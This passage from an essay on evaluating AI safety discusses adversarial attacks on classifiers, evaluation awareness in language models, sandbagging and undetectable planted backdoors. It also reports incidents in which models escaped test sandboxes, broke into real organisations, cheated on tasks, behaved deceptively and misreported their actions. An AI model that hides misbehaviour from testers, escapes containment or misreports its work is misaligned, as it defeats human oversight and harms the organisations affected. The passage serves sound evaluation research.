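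A safety case needs both a list of precautions and an argument for how much risk remains once they are in place. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers review each case, any of whom could veto the training run. A veto is useful, but these reviewers would all work for a company that wants to train the model.

Critics of safety cases argue that they invite confirmation bias, because whoever writes one starts from the conclusion that the program is safe and then looks for support. A team that writes nothing down can have the same bias, and outsiders can at least check a written argument. But a long, orderly document may also make a weak argument look thorough.

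A hospital can reduce the bias by paying a second team to argue that the program is unsafe and giving it the same access to the data as the first team. The hospital should also decide in advance which results would stop the release. It could test its reviewers by planting a serious flaw in a safety case, such as two safeguards that depend on the same record, and seeing whether they find it.

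## Judging safety when an attacker or the program can respond to the test

The rule of three assumes that nobody chooses the cases to make the program fail. Suppose an insurer uses the hospital's X-ray program to approve claims for pneumonia treatment, and a fraudster can alter an X-ray before submitting it. The program's failure rate on ordinary X-rays now matters much less, because the fraudster needs only one alteration that works and can use it in every claim.

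*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) compares a program that fails one time in a billion with one that never fails. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, but someone searching for the failure might find it quickly. Searching is also useful when there is no attacker, because a program that a determined searcher can't break is unlikely to break by accident.

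### Defences that looked strong

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually only slightly, so that a program gets it wrong. To find one for an image classifier, researchers usually keep the network fixed and adjust the image's pixels to increase the error, much as training adjusts the network's numbers to reduce it. The attack calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel, takes a small step that way, undoes any change beyond an agreed limit (often 8 of 256 brightness levels), and repeats.

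Many researchers have proposed defences and reported that this attack failed against them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by changing the image at random. The attack then had no direction to follow, but the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues used approximate gradients instead. If a defence cleaned up the picture first, they calculated the gradient as if the cleaning changed nothing. They completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving the networks at most 9% accurate on attacked images, and partly broke the seventh. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, did as well as its designers had claimed,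 though that meant only 47% accuracy under attack.

In 2017 almost nobody tested a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed for that particular defence, but by 2020 nearly everybody did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Almost all of the defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, but the researchers broke every one. Their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools, though no single attack would have worked on all 13. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't mean that every defence fails.

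An attack can fail because the defence is good or because the attack contains a mistake, and the builder of the defence would much rather believe the defence is good. Carlini and colleagues quote Feynman's warning about fooling yourself, and ask builders who have finished a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger adaptive attacks could also get past language models' defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads).

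### How to test a defence

Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The insurer's threat model might assume that the fraudster wants a healthy X-ray flagged as pneumonia, knows exactly how the program and its defence work, and can change each pixel by up to 3%. Without such limits, the claim that the program is secure is either untestable or trivially false. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak. The defender may still keep a password or key secret if it is easy to replace.

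A threat model can also be precise but unrealistic. Limits on pixel changes are convenient for researchers, but a real fraudster might submit an ill person's X-ray instead. An attack outside the stated limits doesn't refute the builders' claim, but it may show that the claim was of little use to the insurer.

The tester then has to check that the attack works. It should succeed against the same program without the defence. Allowing larger changes should make it succeed more often, and with no limit on their size it should reduce the program to guessing. If random changes fool the program where the gradient attack fails, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

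Suppose a testing team never breaks a sound defence and breaks 30% of weak ones. When the team fails to break a defence, the odds that the defence is sound rise by a factor of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the team breaks 95% of weak defences, the factor is 1/0.05, or 20. The insurer could estimate the share of weak defences the team breaks by giving it some defences with known weaknesses.

### Programs that recognise a test

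A program can also respond to a test without any outside attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory emissions tests. On the road they emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that American rules allowed. Volkswagen designed its cars to do this, but a language model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. A model that recognizes it is being tested is said to have evaluation awareness.

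Suppose a model fails in a share *q* of cases in real use. It recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. It fails at rate *q* in the other tests, so testers observe an overall failure rate of (1 − *r*)*q*. If *q* is 5% and *r* is 80%, they observe a rate of 1%.

Recognition also weakens the evidence from a set of tests with no failures. With *r* = 0.8, only 200 of 1,000 tests could have revealed a problem, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 0.3%. Adding more tests of the same kind helps, but each one counts as only a fifth of a test that the model doesn't recognise.

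An evaluator needs to know *r* to correct a score this way, and published rates vary widely. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a rate for a 2025 Anthropic model, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives one for the later Claude Opus 4.7. Forkast reports results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's latest system card, the report a company publishes with a new model. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen.

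| Model | What the testers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model called out the test or refused to answer | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model said it was in a test | about 9% |
| GPT-5.5, a pre-release version | Model said it was in a test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model said it was in a test | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs of awareness, linked to a choice the model made | 32% |
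| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Six OpenAI models, in a safety test | Model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six, in real use | Model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 4.6% to 23.5% |

These rates come from different tests and count different things, so they don't show which company's models are most aware. The choice of rate matters, because an observed failure rate of 1% becomes 1.2% if *r* is 0.16 but about 6% if *r* is 0.84.

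A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models' internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet in more than 93.9% of samples the models' answers showed no sign of awareness. The internal difference is limited evidence that the models recognised the tests, because test prompts may be worded differently from ordinary ones, and the activity could reflect only that wording.

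Asking models directly has a similar weakness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) has models sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Coding sessions make up 44% of its real transcripts but only 24% of its tests, so a model could be right 62% of the time by calling every coding session real and every chat a test. Evaluators should therefore look at coding and chat results separately.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

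The formula assumes that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. The best evidence on this assumption comes from experiments that change only whether the model recognises the test, much as Pfungst changed the cue he thought Clever Hans was using.

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take "covert actions" such as lying or secretly breaking rules. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3. But the trained models also more often mentioned that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those remarks from a model's reasoning and rarer when they added them. So recognising a test probably explains part of the improvement. But Apollo Research also saw models misbehave after correctly guessing what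 a test was for, so recognition doesn't always prevent bad behaviour.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler on a task where models tend to cheat. One added sentence told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

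*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another in which the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model.

Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The real cases matched the test cases only roughly,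 and harder cases may have caused both the wrong guesses and the failures. Still, applying the formula here would have corrected the score in the wrong direction.

A more general formula covers both tests that make a model look too safe and tests that make it look too dangerous. Let *a* be the failure rate when the model classifies a case as a test, *b* the failure rate when it doesn't, and *u* the share of real cases that it wrongly classifies as tests. The failure rate in use minus the rate in testing is then (*r* − *u*)(*b* − *a*). If *a* is larger than *b*, as it seems to have been in the warnings test, and the model classifies cases as tests more often in testing than in use (*r* > *u*), the test makes the model look too dangerous.

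None of this shows that a model wants to deceive its testers. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Transformer reports that Anthropic suspects recognising a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient. Hospital staff may wash their hands more carefully when an inspector is watching, and the rate the inspector records will be too high whether or not they mean to deceive. The motive matters more for predicting what the model would do if it had a strong reason to misbehave, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

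### Allowing for recognition

An evaluator who can't measure *r* can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain a result. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Mythos 5.2 went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.2 was no better but stayed inside the sandbox whenever it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise 85% of the scenarios (1 − 3.1/21), even if Mythos 5.1 had recognised none.

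Anthropic measured a recognition rate of 43% for Mythos 5.2, which would raise the 3.1% only to 5.4%. That rate comes from other tests, so the rate in the sandbox may differ, but it would have to be about twice as high to explain the whole improvement. cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 shows awareness but gives little or no estimate of how this changes its behaviour. Repeating each test with and without a sentence like peralice's would be a simple first step towards estimating that.

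Testers can also make tests more realistic, though this gets harder with each generation of models. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that a model can tell that even a simulation built from real conversations is a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than it can detect.

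For this reason, developers combine tests with other evidence. OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour. These agents found models that had used other people's credentials or made up records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that such a search doesn't show how often the problems occur in real use. Monitoring real use can show this, but only after the model has started doing real work.

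If the remaining doubt is too large, the evaluator should make a smaller claim. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends in a restricted safety claim instead of a score. One outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. For the hospital, a restricted claim might be "We found no wrong doses in 1,000 test letters, but the program's reasoning mentioned a test in at least 400 of them."

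### When nobody tried hard enough

A test of what a model can do depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and budget to bring out its best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less useful or less dangerous than it is. As an earlier section described, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on puzzle games. A similar change could let a model pass a test of a dangerous skill that it had previously failed.

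Gal points out that testers who look for the worst a malicious user could do measure only a lower bound on the risk, because someone else could always try harder. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 1% of attempts, testers who try once will probably conclude that it can't do the task. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). The risk also depends heavily on whether that person can tell which attempt worked.

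Testers can also exaggerate the risk, because the most harmful result from hundreds of prompts is partly due to luck, just as the best score from many variants is. Gal therefore recommends measuring the harm on questions that the testers didn't use to choose the prompt. He also advises having one group design the measure and a different group try to push it up.

A low score may also come from sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. Kumari reports Anthropic's view that a model could do this on a person's instructions or on its own.

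A report that a model "can't" do something should therefore state who tried, for how long, with which tools, and how many times. A graph of success against effort is more informative than a single score. If success is still rising when the testers stop, they have found only how much the model could do with that much effort. They should also try their methods on a model known to have the skill, to check that the methods can reveal it. They should repeat the test whenever better tools appear, even if the model hasn't changed.

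### Planted behaviour that no test can find

In some cases, more effort wouldn't help. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it slightly. The program otherwise behaves like one trained without a backdoor.

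One version uses digital signatures, codes that are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. Only an input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the program behaves differently from one without the backdoor.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures with a realistic amount of computing, and that the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a result for testers who can inspect the whole program and its training data, but it covers only certain simple kinds of learned program and assumes that some other mathematical problems are hard. They summarize their work as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible, which goes further than their proofs. The results concern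 backdoors that builders plant on purpose, and are not evidence that ordinary training produces one or that any program on sale contains one.

The bank has some defences that don't require finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. This is expensive, and helps little if the bank also relies on the company to design the procedure. Adding random noise to each application can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are. Retraining the program a little may leave the backdoor intact. A buyer therefore needs a reason to trust the builder other than the program's test results.

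### When the test isn't sealed

Testers who give a model a hacking exercise assume the targets are fake and the model can't reach the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

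These incidents are hard to interpret as measurements, because a model that attacked a real company it mistook for part of an exercise might not attack one it knew was real. The company suffers the same damage either way. Kumari reports that OpenAI's models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it, which looks like reward hacking on a much larger scale.

Engineers should check that a test is sealed before any model runs. They can have ordinary software try to reach outside addresses, and confirm that every attempt fails and sets off an alarm. Somebody also has to be ready to respond to the alarm. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI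 stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later.

### A release that testing stopped

Safety tests can still catch faults that matter. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

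The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, so a company that measured only usefulness would have seen an improvement. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so the unfavourable result is more credible than a favourable one would have been.

Evaluation awareness probably doesn't account for the newer model's higher failure rate. If both models recognised about the same share of tests and behaved well in those, both measured failure rates would be too low, but the newer model would still fail more often. The warnings study shows that a test can also cause failures, so the true difference between the models may be smaller or larger than OpenAI measured.

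One stopped release doesn't show how often such tests catch a bad model, because nobody knows how many faulty models have passed. A developer could estimate the detection rate by training models with known faults and giving them to testers who don't know which models are faulty or what the faults are.
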